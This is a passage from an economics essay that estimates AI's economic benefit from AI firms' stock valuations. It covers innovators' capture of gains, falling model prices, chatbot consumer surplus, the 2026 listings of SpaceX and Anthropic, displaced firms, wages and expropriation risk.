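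The methods also cover different versions of the technology. Task studies usually combine measured cost savings from existing tools with an estimate of how widely companies will use them. Managers ordering data centres for 2027 are planning for unreleased models, and shareholders are paying for profits after 2040. If AI keeps improving quickly, a task study's estimate will be too low even if all its inputs were correct when measured. For this reason, I would give Acemoglu's figure little weight as a forecast, though it is still useful as an estimate of what early tools could have done by themselves.

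The 45% in the table is calculated as if none of the $27 trillion came from lower discount rates, profits taken from rivals or profits earned abroad, so it is better read as a measure of how much needs explaining than as a forecast. Bond yields also fell around major model releases, which doesn't suggest that investors expect such growth.

The investment method leaves out spillovers, the benefits of AI in the rest of the economy. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment* (2026), Jessica Wachter agreed that the GDP estimates are too low in this respect, because in the model AI companies grow while output everywhere else stays the same.

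But that assumption could also make the estimates too high. When a bank buys AI services, their cost is subtracted from the bank's contribution to GDP. If the bank spends an extra $1 million on AI and produces no more than before, the AI company's contribution rises by $1 million and the bank's falls by the same amount. Sales to businesses add to GDP only if the customers produce more or save on something else.

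So far there is little sign of this in customers' profits. PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Spending Not Boosting Corporate Earnings* (2026) reports that higher AI spending had not brought a corresponding rise in earnings by August. Lichtenberg's *AI's boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says* (2026) reports that two months later the investment firm Apollo found "zero financial payoff" outside Big Tech. Output could still be rising while profits are flat, since competition may force companies to pass their savings on to buyers. But flat profits make it harder to argue that the customers' results already justify the investment.

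### Do managers invest rationally?

Wachter and Wachter's entire calculation depends on the assumption that managers spend money only where they expect it to pay. Jessica Wachter acknowledged this assumption to The Capitol Forum and defended it by pointing out that the largest American companies have mostly invested well over the past 20 years.

The 2.7 therefore reflects managers' beliefs. It is roughly the smallest rise in productivity they must expect for the investment to break even, and they must expect more if they hope for exceptional profits. If they are too optimistic, the true rise will be smaller than this. Telecommunications companies laid far more fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s than their customers then needed, and the same calculation applied to them would have produced a large but mistaken estimate.

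Managers can also overinvest without being wrong about the technology. If the winner of a race gets most of the market, each company may build enough capacity to be that winner, so that together they build too much. This is the same fallacy of aggregation as with share prices, applied to data centres. To account for it, Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation for each company, assuming that each company expects to be the only survivor.

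| Company | Investment in 2022 | Investment in 2024–2027 | Implied rise in productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $64 billion | $700 billion | 2.0-fold |
| Meta | $31 billion | $441 billion | 2.5-fold |
| Alphabet | $31 billion | $579 billion | 3.1-fold |
| Microsoft | $24 billion | $534 billion | 3.6-fold |
| Oracle | $5 billion | $198 billion | 6.1-fold |

They conclude that the implied rise is large for each company too, but this doesn't test whether the companies are racing for the same customers. The average of the five results, weighted by investment in 2022, has to be 2.7 because the formula only splits the same total into parts. If all five companies were building for the same customers, the table would show the same high numbers.

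Managers could also be investing too little. A company with market power may hold back capacity to keep prices high, and some managers avoid risk or dislike change. In those cases the true rise in productivity would exceed 2.7. Jessica Wachter sees the five companies as fierce competitors, which makes them unlikely to hold back capacity for now.

Revenue gives a more direct test. On Wachter and Wachter's assumptions, Microsoft's capital grows from $96 billion to about $346 billion. To earn a 15% return and cover 25% depreciation, that capital must bring in about $138 billion a year after staff, electricity and other running costs. Microsoft's AI business had annualized revenue of $37 billion in early 2026, up 123% from a year earlier. Two more years at that pace would take it to $184 billion. Running costs must be subtracted from that, but revenue from ordinary cloud computing would also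 pay for part of the capital. Microsoft's spending could therefore turn out to be rational if its AI sales more than double in each of those two years.

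## Profits lost to competition and gains kept by consumers

Dividing $17.6 billion of extra profit by capital's one-third share of income gave $52.8 billion of extra output. That figure covers what investors and workers earn but leaves out the gain to buyers when a product is worth more to them than its price. If competition forces AI firms to pass on most of their savings, a small rise in profit can accompany a very large benefit to everyone else.

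### How a cost saving reaches buyers

Suppose it costs $10 to translate a legal contract, and competition between translators keeps the price at $10. An AI firm then learns to do the same work for $4, which saves society $6 on every contract. If the firm charges $7, it earns $3 and the customer saves the other $3.

Rivals will copy the method or find their own way to cut costs. The table assumes the firm has to give up a fifth of its remaining margin each year to keep its customers.

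| Year | Price | Firm's profit | Buyer's saving | Firm's share of the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7.00 | $3.00 | $3.00 | 50% |
| 2 | $6.40 | $2.40 | $3.60 | 40% |
| 5 | $5.23 | $1.23 | $4.77 | 20% |
| 10 | $4.40 | $0.40 | $5.60 | 7% |

The benefit is still $6 per contract in the tenth year, but buyers get nearly all of it. Lower prices also attract people who would not have paid $10, and the table leaves them out. For example, someone who values a translation at $8 gains $1 when the price is $7.

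### Calculating the capture share

The capture share compares the present value of the producer's profit with the present value of the whole benefit. Let B be the yearly benefit, α the fraction the producer keeps in the first year, and λ the fraction of the remaining profit that competition removes each year. At a discount rate of r, the whole benefit is worth B/r and the profit is worth αB/(r + λ). Dividing the second by the first gives

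capture share = α × r/(r + λ).

(If the benefit grows by g a year, r − g replaces r.) The translation firm starts with half the benefit, but at a discount rate of 8% its capture share is 14%. The next table uses the same discount rate.

| Producer's share in the first year | Loses 5% of its profit a year | Loses 20% | Loses 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| 50% | 31% | 14% | 7% |
| 90% | 55% | 26% | 12% |

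A producer that starts with 90% and loses half its profit every year ends up with less than one that starts with 50% and loses a fifth.

For AI, the formula applies to each improvement separately. When a laboratory releases a better model, the old model's abilities become cheap, and the laboratory can charge a high price only for what the new model adds. Its total profit can therefore look steady for years while buyers get most of the benefit from every model it has released.

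### Nordhaus's 2.2%

The best-known estimate of the capture share comes from William Nordhaus's 2004 working paper *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, which covers the US non-farm business sector from 1948 to 2001. Schumpeterian profits are the rents innovators earn beyond the normal return for investing and bearing risk. NBER's summary of the paper, *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), reports Nordhaus's estimate that innovators kept 7% of the benefit at first and lost 20% of the resulting profit each year, so that over time they captured about 2.2% of the total. The formula above gives the same 2.2% at a discount rate of about 9%.

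The method links profits to productivity. In a simplified version, productivity growth of h a year adds αh to profit margins each year, while competition removes a fraction λ of the existing margin. Margins settle where the two are equal:

innovation profits/sales = αh/λ.

If productivity grew 2% a year and innovators initially kept 50% of the gains, then lost 10% of that share each year, innovation profits would be 10% of sales. (The NBER summary gives 2%, apparently by mistake, because it also puts these profits at half of a return to capital equal to 20% of sales.) If American innovators had kept that much, companies would have earned far more than their cost of capital. Non-financial corporations actually earned an average after-tax return of 5.9% over the preceding 40 years, close to their cost of capital. Nordhaus attributed only about 0.2 percentage points of the return on capital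 to innovation.

Average profits show only the ratio of α to λ, but the capture share changes fairly little when both are scaled together. Halving both would leave profits unchanged and lower the share from 2.2% to 1.7%, and doubling both would raise it to 2.6%. The larger problem is that 2.2% is an average over very different industries. Drug companies can patent their inventions, for example, but nobody can own an advance in weather forecasting once it is public.

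Nordhaus also applied the model to the internet boom. Suppose productivity growth in computers, software and telecommunications, which made up about 5% of output, had jumped from 5% to 15% a year after 1995. If entrepreneurs could keep 90% of the benefit, their companies would have gained about $6 trillion in value, close to what such companies actually gained by 2000. With Nordhaus's own estimates of α and λ, the gain would have been only $400 billion. Investors may have been right about the technology but overestimated how much of the benefit companies would keep.

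Working backwards from share prices can therefore greatly overstate the total benefit investors expect. Dividing the $6 trillion by 2.2% gives a benefit of about $270 trillion, more than 25 times US GDP in 2000, which investors clearly did not expect. To infer the benefit they did expect, a researcher needs the share they expected companies to capture, which can be much higher than the share companies will actually keep.

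### Prices for a given capability

The price of a given level of AI performance is falling fast. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculates what it cost to run models on tests of science, mathematics and software engineering between April 2024 and November 2025. The calculation includes the number of tokens each model used, since a model that reasons at length can be cheap per token but expensive per answer. Among the models that offered the best value, the price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had earlier found drops of 9- to 900-fold a year, but it measured prices per token.

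Falling prices do not prove that margins are shrinking, because costs are falling too. To separate the two effects, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, whose prices should stay close to the cost of computing because anyone can run them. Closed-model prices fell only slightly faster than open-weight prices. Better algorithms, which cut prices about threefold a year, therefore contributed more to the decline than competition between sellers did.

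Passing on a lower cost moves money to buyers. If the cost of a task falls from $5 to 50 cents and the price falls from $10 to $1, the seller still has a 50% margin but must sell ten times as many tasks to earn the same profit.

Laboratories can avoid this by selling better models. Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running the most capable models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because these models are larger and reason for longer. Open-weight models offered the best value at low and medium prices, while closed models made the fewest errors. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that token prices also fall more slowly for mid-range models, halving every 1.55 years, compared with every 1.1 years for economy models.

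The price cuts of summer 2026 followed the same pattern. OpenAI announced its small model GPT-5.6 Luna on 26 June at $1 per million input tokens and cut the price to 20 cents on 30 July. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, notes that without the cut Luna would have been worse value than the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. Costs rarely fall by 80% in five weeks, so much of the cut probably came out of OpenAI's margin. OpenAI also cut the price of a mid-range model by 20%, undercutting the Chinese model Kimi K3. But according to 凤凰网's *中美AI大模型竞争加剧* (2026), it left the price of its flagship unchanged and charged more for a faster version.

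That protection may not last. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper versions of their flagship models within hours of each other, as Nolan (2026) reported in *What AI slowdown?*

### Margins at the laboratories and their suppliers

Anthropic's accounts show that a laboratory may keep little of this revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, the company's revenue rose 47% from the previous quarter to $17.0 billion, but it made an operating loss of $567 million. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its operating margin, excluding share-based pay and charges for matching employees' donations, fell from 19% to 15%. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the previous quarter. That is 3.4% of what revenue would otherwise have been, a small loss when the price of a given capability was falling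 several-fold a year. Customers seem to spend most of their savings on better models or more use.

Computing was the larger expense. *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026) puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at $9.86 billion, or 58% of revenue. The share was 48% in the second quarter, based on figures from the research firm Sacra, which warns that this spending includes more than the cost of answering customers' requests. Some of the increase should be temporary because Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of computing under short-term contracts, which cost far more than its multi-year ones.

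Much of what the laboratories spend becomes profit for their suppliers. Brightman reported in July that gross margins were near 75% at Nvidia and above 60% at TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips. As long as chips are scarce, their makers can keep part of the benefit that the laboratories lose to competition. In the invented example, the $500 billion gain covers listed AI firms as a group, so the group's profit does not change if a laboratory pays $1 billion more to a chipmaker in the same group. It falls only when the money goes to customers through competition or to a firm outside the group.

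Scale could help today's leaders keep more of their profits. A new laboratory without Anthropic's multi-year computing contracts would have to pay the higher short-term prices. But large commitments can also intensify competition, because a company that must pay for its data centres whether or not customers use them has a reason to cut prices until they are full.

The evidence on customer loyalty is also mixed. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that existing customers spend roughly nine times as much as they did a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). But switching could become easier. Brightman describes software that sends each task to whichever provider offers the best price and performance, so customers can change providers without rebuilding anything. Governments could raise the capture share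 by restricting open-weight models, but this wouldn't make AI any more useful.

### What chatbots are worth to their users

Economists have also tried to measure consumers' gains directly. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a payment, chosen at random for each person, of between $1 and $500. The share of people who refuse each offer forms a demand curve, and the area under it is the average compensation users require. Someone who gives up a tool also stops paying for it, so the answers measure consumer surplus, the value of a product beyond its price.

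| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average compensation for one month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median compensation for one month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| US users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The yearly surplus is the average compensation times the number of users times 12. It had reached $183 billion by July 2026, according to Nguyen in *What is generative AI worth?* The number of users had grown since March, while the average value per user had fallen slightly.

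The gap between the average and the median shows that the total depends on a minority of enthusiasts. In the March survey, 12% of respondents refused even $500. The calculation counts their valuations as $500, so they contribute about $60 of the $124.50 average. Their true valuations could be much higher, or they might accept less if offered real money. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that hypothetical answers can be biased, but they expect any bias to be similar in each survey, which makes the estimated growth more reliable than the level.

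AI providers receive far less than these sums. An earlier estimate by Collis and Brynjolfsson, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), put the consumer surplus for 2024 at $97 billion. Four leading providers had about $7 billion of US revenue, or about 7% of surplus and revenue combined. For 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues use worldwide consumer revenue of $14.2 billion as an upper limit on US revenue, which would put the providers' share at 11% at most. Their profit must be a smaller share still, since they have to pay for computing.

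This suggests a very low capture share for consumer chatbots today, but shareholders are paying for future profits. Companies may be giving chatbots away to win users they plan to charge later. The survey offers some evidence that charging them will be difficult. Respondents used 2.6 AI products on average, and those who used several did not value AI significantly more than those who used one. The value respondents placed on AI also did not differ clearly between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. If people see the products as interchangeable, a company that raises its price will lose customers.

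GDP leaves out most of this benefit because it values products at their market prices. A free chatbot that saves someone an evening of paperwork adds almost nothing to GDP, even if the person would have paid $50 for the help. When AI makes an existing paid service cheaper, statisticians can capture part of the gain by adjusting for the lower price. If the price of a translation falls from $10 to $4 and people buy the same number, spending falls by 60%, but a correct price index also falls by 60%, so measured output stays the same. Buyers can then spend the savings on other things. Statisticians can't make this adjustment for a product that is both new and free, because it has no earlier price to compare with.

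Consumer surplus and GDP overlap somewhat. Almost half of the respondents use AI at work, and they may value it partly for time savings that already raise their employers' output.

### From $17.6 billion of profit to $800 billion of benefit

The AI firms' $440 billion of profit news requires extra profits of either $17.6 billion next year, growing by 4% a year forever, or $65.6 billion a year for ten years. The next table divides these profits by three possible capture shares.

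| Capture share | Benefit next year, if profit grows forever | Yearly benefit, if profit lasts ten years | Present value of the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | $800 billion | $3.0 trillion | $20 trillion |
| 10% | $176 billion | $656 billion | $4.4 trillion |
| 30% | $59 billion | $219 billion | $1.5 trillion |

At 2.2%, next year's benefit would equal 2.5% or 9.5% of US GDP, although much of it would go to other countries and GDP would include only part of it. This calculation replaces the earlier division by capital's share of income, because doing both would count some gains twice.

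The ten-year column probably overstates the yearly benefit because it assumes that the benefit ends when the profit does. Buyers usually keep the better product after competition ends a firm's profit. If a benefit worth $20 trillion today continues forever at a constant level, it comes to $1.6 trillion a year instead of $3.0 trillion.

A bigger concern is whether 2.2% applies to these firms. In the residual income calculation, they were earning $640 billion a year more than the normal return on their capital. Dividing that by 2.2% gives a yearly benefit of $29 trillion, almost as large as the US economy. The $800 billion from a single release is more than four times what Americans say all chatbots are worth to them beyond the price. Including business customers and other countries would raise the survey figure, but the gap still suggests that 2.2% is too low for large listed companies. Investors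 value these companies partly because they have been unusually good at protecting their profits, while Nordhaus's average also covers innovators who kept almost none of the gains.

On the other hand, a capture share of 30% requires roughly that producers start with half of the benefit and lose only 5% of their profit each year. Chipmakers might manage that while chips are scarce, but it is hard to reconcile with the price cuts of 2026 for the laboratories. A share between these two figures seems more plausible for the group, but no one has measured it.

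Even an accurate average might not describe the next dollar of profit. Profit equals the capture share s times the total benefit B, so it can change for two reasons:

change in profit = s × change in B + B × change in s.

Suppose AI already provides benefits of $2 trillion a year. If investors learn that the AI firms will keep 3.08% of this instead of 2.2%, expected profit rises by $17.6 billion and their shares gain as much as before, but the total benefit does not change. Dividing the added profit by 2.2% would still give an $800 billion increase in benefits.

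### When share prices overstate the benefit

Greater market power can raise profits while making society poorer. Suppose the translation firm from the earlier example, which spends $4 on each translation and charges $7, sells a million translations a year. It then buys its main rival and raises the price to $9. A tenth of its customers, who value a translation at $8 on average, stop buying.

The firm now earns $5 on each of 900,000 translations, so its profit rises from $3.0 million to $4.5 million. The remaining customers pay an extra $1.8 million and those who leave lose $100,000 in benefits, so buyers lose $1.9 million in total. Society as a whole is $400,000 worse off, even though the firm's shares would rise.

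Profits can also exceed the total benefit when they come from wages. Suppose a customer pays an AI firm $95 million for a service that replaces workers who earned $100 million, and the service costs $50 million to run. The AI firm makes $45 million and the customer saves $5 million. If the workers can earn only $70 million elsewhere, they lose $30 million. The total benefit is $20 million, less than half the AI firm's profit. If many companies replaced workers this way, capital's share of income would rise, and stock prices would increase by much more than output.

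The shares of companies that buy AI can help distinguish these cases. If AI firms gain because they can charge more for the same service, their customers' shares should fall relative to the market. If the service has improved, customers should gain too, at least until their competitors adopt it. The test would not detect the replaced workers' losses, though, because the customer in that example also benefits.

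## Gains that go to unlisted firms, new entrants and workers

The $17.6 billion of extra profit in the running example goes to AI firms already listed on the stock market. Owners of private companies, future founders and employees whose skills become more valuable will also profit from AI, while some listed companies will lose. A stock index captures only some of these gains and losses.

### What an index measures

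An index's return is the gain on the companies already in it. When a company joins, the index provider adjusts a divisor to keep the index's level the same. The index's return therefore excludes any gains the company made while it was private.

The total value of listed shares can overstate gains, because it jumps when a private company lists even if nobody has become richer. Jovanovic (2000), in *Technology and the Stock Market*, reports that the value of US shares rose about twelvefold relative to national output over 113 years. Profits can't have outgrown output by that much, so part of the rise probably came from more of the country's companies being listed.

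Pay is the largest source of income that a US stock index leaves out. If workers receive two thirds of a US GDP of $31.5 trillion, they earn about $21 trillion a year, and investors can't buy shares in that income. A US index also leaves out most companies listed abroad, such as the Korean chipmaker Samsung, and foreigners own some of the shares it does include.

### How computers may have lowered share prices

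A new technology can push the stock market down at first. Greenwood and Jovanovic (1999), in *The IT Revolution and the Stock Market*, observe that a single entrepreneur often develops the invention, and years pass before that person's company lists or a listed company buys it. Meanwhile, investors mark down large, old firms that they expect to stick with familiar methods.

US share values fell from 113% of GDP in 1968 to 45% in 1974 and stayed near that level for ten years. Intel had developed its second computer chip by late 1972, and within two years a capable programmer could buy an affordable personal computer. But Microsoft didn't list until 1986. By 1996 the market was worth 132% of GDP, and companies already listed in 1968 accounted for less than a fifth of the rise after 1981.

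Hobijn and Jovanovic (2001), in *The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market*, model this as new capital that destroys old capital after a delay. Investors foresee the destruction, so the old capital loses value at once. In an earlier version of the paper, they list the assumptions this requires: investors foresaw the computer revolution by early 1973, established firms resisted it, and the threat of takeover was too weak to force them to change until the mid-1980s.

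Several facts fit this account. In 1973 and 1974, shares fell most in industries that used information technology heavily. From 1974 to 1982, small companies' shares outperformed the S&P 500 by a factor of nearly four, and mergers surged in 1980, as one would expect if large firms were badly run. Households also saved less after the crash, which Jovanovic takes as a sign that they expected higher incomes. I find the saving evidence weak, because most households owned few shares and inflation was reducing the return on savings.

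The obvious rival explanation is the oil shock of 1973. Jovanovic objects that expensive oil should have hurt current earnings more than future ones, so share values should have risen relative to output. This argument holds only if investors expected the shock to fade. The stronger objections are that oil was a small part of most companies' costs and that shares in oil-intensive industries fell no more than others.

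Higher discount rates are harder to rule out as a cause of the fall in stock prices. The price-earnings ratio of the S&P 500 fell from 19.5 in December 1972 to 7.5 two years later. If companies paid out half their earnings, the constant-growth formula implies that the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate widened from about 2.6 to 6.7 percentage points. Investors may have required a return about four points higher, expected growth about four points lower, or some of each. Franco Modigliani and Richard Cohn argued in 1979 that investors had mistakenly discounted real profits at nominal interest rates, which inflation had raised. Productivity growth also slowed after 1973 and stayed slow for about two decades, so investors would have had reason to be pessimistic about the old economy even without computers.

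Campbell's decomposition can't settle the matter because it would count both a fall caused by expected displacement and a rise caused by optimism about AI as discount-rate news.

Companies that had listed before 1935 lost 2.2% of their share of the market each year until the early 1970s and 3.4% a year after 1974. Assuming an 8% discount rate and 4% market growth, that acceleration would lower the old firms' value by about a sixth. The actual fall relative to GDP was 60%. On this rough estimate, displacement explains perhaps a quarter of the crash, though investors may have feared more displacement than occurred.

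### Which AI companies are listed

Two of the three best-known American laboratories whose main product is AI now have their own stock listing or a listed parent, but none did until June 2026.

SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, sold shares at $135 and began trading on 12 June. WTOP News' *SpaceX stock soars in debut and makes Elon Musk the first trillionaire* (2026) put its value at $1.96 trillion at the opening price, and El-Balad's *SPCX Stock* (2026) gave $1.9 trillion on 7 December. SpaceX was known mostly for rockets and satellites, so its share price is an imprecise measure of what investors expect from xAI. The research firm Morningstar also valued the whole company at far less than the market did, at $780 billion at the time of the listing, according to Tech Times' *SpaceX IPO Opens at $135 on Nasdaq* (2026).

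Anthropic followed on 19 November. It sold shares at $83 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Bhuiyan put its value at $1.3 trillion as of the first day's close, or more if promised shares are included.

OpenAI is still private and has moved its listing to the first half of 2027. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, that it was an "ill-advised moment to go public". *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (Reuters, 2026) reports that investors put in new money in early November. *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes) adds that in September OpenAI had sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, then lowered its target to no more than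 $20 billion at $1.25 trillion because investors were less interested than it had hoped. If OpenAI were listed, its share price would have shown that disappointment daily. Buyers in private rounds also often get rights that ordinary shareholders lack, so multiplying the price they pay per share by the total number of shares can overstate the company's value.

### What a listing changes

Suppose a researcher tracks listed AI firms worth $20 trillion and adds SpaceX and Anthropic when they list. The group is then worth about $23.2 trillion, so an abnormal return of 2.5% comes to $580 billion instead of $500 billion, even though adding the two firms did not change how much investors expect from AI. Following a fixed group of firms avoids this false jump but leaves out news about the newcomers.

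Stock indexes take in new companies only gradually. Most large indexes weight a company by the shares the public can trade. Anthropic sold about 980 million shares, which is 5 to 7% of the company depending on how one counts the total. If an index counted only those shares, Anthropic would enter at about $95 billion. A 10% rise in its price would then add less than $10 billion to the index, while its owners would gain $130 billion or more. SpaceX sold a smaller fraction, about 4%.

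Joining an index also moves a company's share price for reasons unrelated to AI. Tech Times reported that funds tracking MSCI indexes, with $5.79 trillion of assets, had to buy SpaceX shares within ten trading days. A price rise during those days could reflect the forced buying alone.

New listings are also hard to use in event studies. Anthropic's shares closed 17% above the offer price on a day when US indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Companies usually offer new shares below what they expect the market to pay, so much of the 17% was probably that discount rather than unexpected good news about the company. A standard event study needs 120 trading days to estimate α and β, so one on Anthropic won't be possible until about May 2027.

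Investors can get some exposure to private AI laboratories through listed companies that own stakes in them. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Amazon and Alphabet own parts of Anthropic. If listed companies held 30% of a private laboratory and its value rose by $100 billion, $30 billion of that gain would belong to their shareholders. In companies worth trillions of dollars, a gain of that size is hard to distinguish from everything else that moves their share prices.

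### From $17.6 billion to $29 billion

Suppose the listed firms in the running example receive 60% of all the extra profit from the new model. The total extra profit next year is then $17.6 billion/0.6, or about $29 billion, of which about $12 billion goes to private and foreign companies. If the extra profit lasts only ten years, the listed firms' $65.6 billion a year implies a total of about $109 billion a year.

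This assumes that the listed firms' 60% share never changes, which is doubtful for an industry this young. If the total extra profit grows by 4% a year but newcomers take 3.4% of the listed firms' share each year, as happened to the old companies after 1974, the listed firms' own extra profit barely grows. To justify a $440 billion gain, their extra profit must start at about $33 billion and the total at about $55 billion. Much of the difference would go to companies that don't exist yet.

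Gains that go to new entrants can be large. The companies that listed in the 1920s, when electricity and the car were spreading, were worth nearly $1.5 trillion in 1998, more than the companies that listed in any other decade before the 1960s. An investor who owned every listed share in 1919 would have owned none of them. Jovanovic points out that the companies that listed in the 1920s survived the crash of 1929 and the Depression unusually well.

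There are some signs that established companies are holding back again. Berman (2026), in *Anthropic IPO coming, but AI having limited revenue and earnings impact*, quotes Torsten Slok, the chief economist of Apollo, as observing that venture-funded start-ups are spending more and more on AI while mainstream companies see it as a cost to cut. This fits the theory of resistance by incumbents, but start-ups also have less reason to watch their bills when they are spending investors' money, and mainstream companies may be right that the latest models aren't worth the price to them.

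### Losses at displaced firms

Losses at listed companies that AI displaces pull the index down. On 3 February 2026, days after Anthropic added plug-ins for legal and other professional work to its office agent Cowork, shares in the information company Thomson Reuters fell by about 16% and those in LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online, by about 20%. Software, financial and asset-management shares together lost about $285 billion, according to press reports.

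Suppose that the invented release causes losses of the same size. The AI firms make up a quarter of the market in that example, so all listed shares are worth $80 trillion. A gain of $440 billion and a loss of $285 billion produce a net gain of $155 billion, or 0.2% of the market. The index moves by more than that on most days, even without major news. Yet investors have changed their valuations of individual companies by $725 billion in total, counting both gains and losses.

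The net $155 billion is the right figure for estimating how much more income all shareholders will receive. The $725 billion is more informative about how much investors expect AI to change the economy, because it includes changes that cancel out in the net figure.

The losses also distort the AI firms' abnormal return. A fall of $285 billion lowers the index by about 0.36%, and with a β of 1.2 the market model then expects the AI firms to fall by 0.43%. They get credit for not doing so. On $20 trillion that adds about $86 billion to the measured gain, none of which is news about AI firms' profits. (A benchmark that leaves out the software companies would avoid this.)

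Total profits can fall even when the technology is a clear improvement. Suppose a software company charges $100 for a service that costs $20 to provide. An AI firm offers the same service for $30, also at a cost of $20, and takes the customer. Shareholders as a group used to earn $80 and now earn $10, while the customer saves $70. If both firms are listed, the market should fall on the news. AI has only moved money from shareholders to buyers, but someone who only added up profits would conclude that it had made the economy poorer.

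Some displaced companies are unlisted too. Private-equity funds own many software firms, and when those firms lose value, the loss may not appear in any price for months. A one-day fall in a share price also reflects investors' fears, which may never come true. Thomson Reuters, for example, could buy the same agents and sell more because of them.

### When workers gain and when they lose

The conversion from profits to output assumed that capital receives a third of all income, so each extra dollar for its owners comes with two dollars of wages. Whether wages rise that much depends on how easily AI can replace workers.

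Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which companies raise their use of capital relative to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to capital. Suppose that AI makes existing machines and software k times as productive while the number of workers stays the same. In the standard model, output relative to its starting level is

[⅓ × kˢ + ⅔]^(1/s), with s = (σ − 1)/σ,

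and capital's share of income is ⅓ × kˢ divided by the sum in brackets. (At σ = 1, where s is zero, output rises by a factor of k^(1/3) and capital's share stays at a third.) The first three rows of the table use k = 2. In the last row, AI instead takes over tasks that people used to do, which raises output by 10% and capital's share to 40%.

| Case | Output | Capital income | Workers' income | Extra output per extra dollar of capital income |
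|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | +20% | −28% | +44% | Capital income falls |
| σ = 1 | +26% | +26% | +26% | $3.00 |
| σ = 2 | +30% | +61% | +14% | $1.45 |
| AI takes over tasks | +10% | +32% | −1% | $0.94 |

At σ = 0.5, people are the bottleneck. If AI drafts contracts in seconds but a lawyer must still check each one, the price of drafting falls and lawyers become scarce. Output rises by a fifth, but the owners of capital receive less than before. Good news about growth would then lower share prices, and someone looking only at the stock market would not know why.

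The last row shows the outcome that workers whom AI could replace have reason to fear. Output grows less than in any other row, but capital income rises by almost a third. A researcher who multiplied the added capital income by three to estimate the added output would therefore overestimate growth more than threefold. The error would be larger if investors also bought AI shares as insurance against this outcome.

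When AI laboratories compete for a small number of researchers, part of what would have been profit goes to those researchers as pay, often in shares. Shareholders then receive less from the same technology, though its effect on output is unchanged.

The data don't yet show which row is closest. Slok finds that revenue per worker is rising at the seven largest technology companies and flat at the other 493 in the S&P 500, but that doesn't show how the money is split. Dessaint reported a drop in job postings at exposed firms, which points towards the last row, but those firms are a selected group and job postings don't measure wages.

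For the invented release, $29 billion of extra profit corresponds to about $88 billion of extra output, or 0.28% of US GDP, if each dollar of capital income comes with three dollars of output. If it comes with 94 cents, the extra output is only about $27 billion, or 0.09% of GDP. Neither estimate deducts anything for displaced firms or foreign earnings.

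## Expropriation, taxation and states where payoffs are worthless

Valuing the AI firms' extra profit as a stream that grows forever assumes that today's shareholders will own it forever. A government could nationalise the firms or tax the profit away, or insiders could keep it for themselves. In more extreme futures, the payments would be worth almost nothing to shareholders because nobody would be alive to spend them or everyone would already have everything they want.

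### A yearly chance of losing everything

Suppose shareholders face a probability h each year of losing their shares without compensation. A payment due in n years reaches them with probability (1 − h)ⁿ. At h = 2%, they have an 82% chance of receiving the payment due in ten years and a 36% chance of receiving the one due in fifty. For small values of h, this has almost the same effect as adding h to the discount rate:

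price = D/(r + h − g),

where D is next year's payment. With a discount rate of 8%, growth of 4% and h = 2%, the $440 billion gain requires 440 × 0.06, or $26.4 billion, of extra profit next year instead of $17.6 billion. The risk matters much less for short-lived profits. If the extra profit lasts only ten years, the required amount rises from $65.6 billion a year to $71.6 billion, because most of the money arrives before a loss becomes likely.

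When a government seizes a company, the profits usually continue and go to the new owner, so $26.4 billion is the better starting point for estimating output. With a capital share of one third, it corresponds to $79 billion of extra output instead of $53 billion.

The 2% also has to be consistent with the firms' total value. If investors feared a 2% yearly loss and expected 4% growth, they would pay only 16.7 times next year's $800 billion, or $13.3 trillion. Since the firms are worth $20 trillion, investors must expect faster growth or accept a lower return. If they expect 6% growth, the denominator is 4% again and the extra profit next year is still $17.6 billion, but that extra profit has to reach $306 billion in the fiftieth year instead of $120 billion.

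All this assumes the release leaves h unchanged, but better AI could easily raise it. Governments may want control of a technology with military uses, voters who lose their jobs may demand a share of the profits, and companies may find more capable systems harder to control. At the values that give $26.4 billion, an increase in h from 2% to 2.13% cancels the gain. An increase to 2.5% would lower the share price by 5.7%, or $1.1 trillion, even though the firms' expected profits had risen. A flat or falling share price after a release is therefore weak evidence that the model disappointed investors.

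### Different ways to lose the profits

The table shows how much extra profit the AI firms must earn next year to justify the $440 billion gain under different threats to their owners. In each case, this extra profit grows by 4% a year and the discount rate is 8%.

| Threat | Extra profit required next year |
|---|---|
| None | $17.6 billion |
| 2% yearly chance of nationalisation without compensation | $26.4 billion |
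| 2% yearly chance of nationalisation, with compensation for half the value | $22.0 billion |
| Insiders take 1% of the shares' value each year | $22.0 billion |
| A certain 30% special tax on the extra profit | $25.1 billion |

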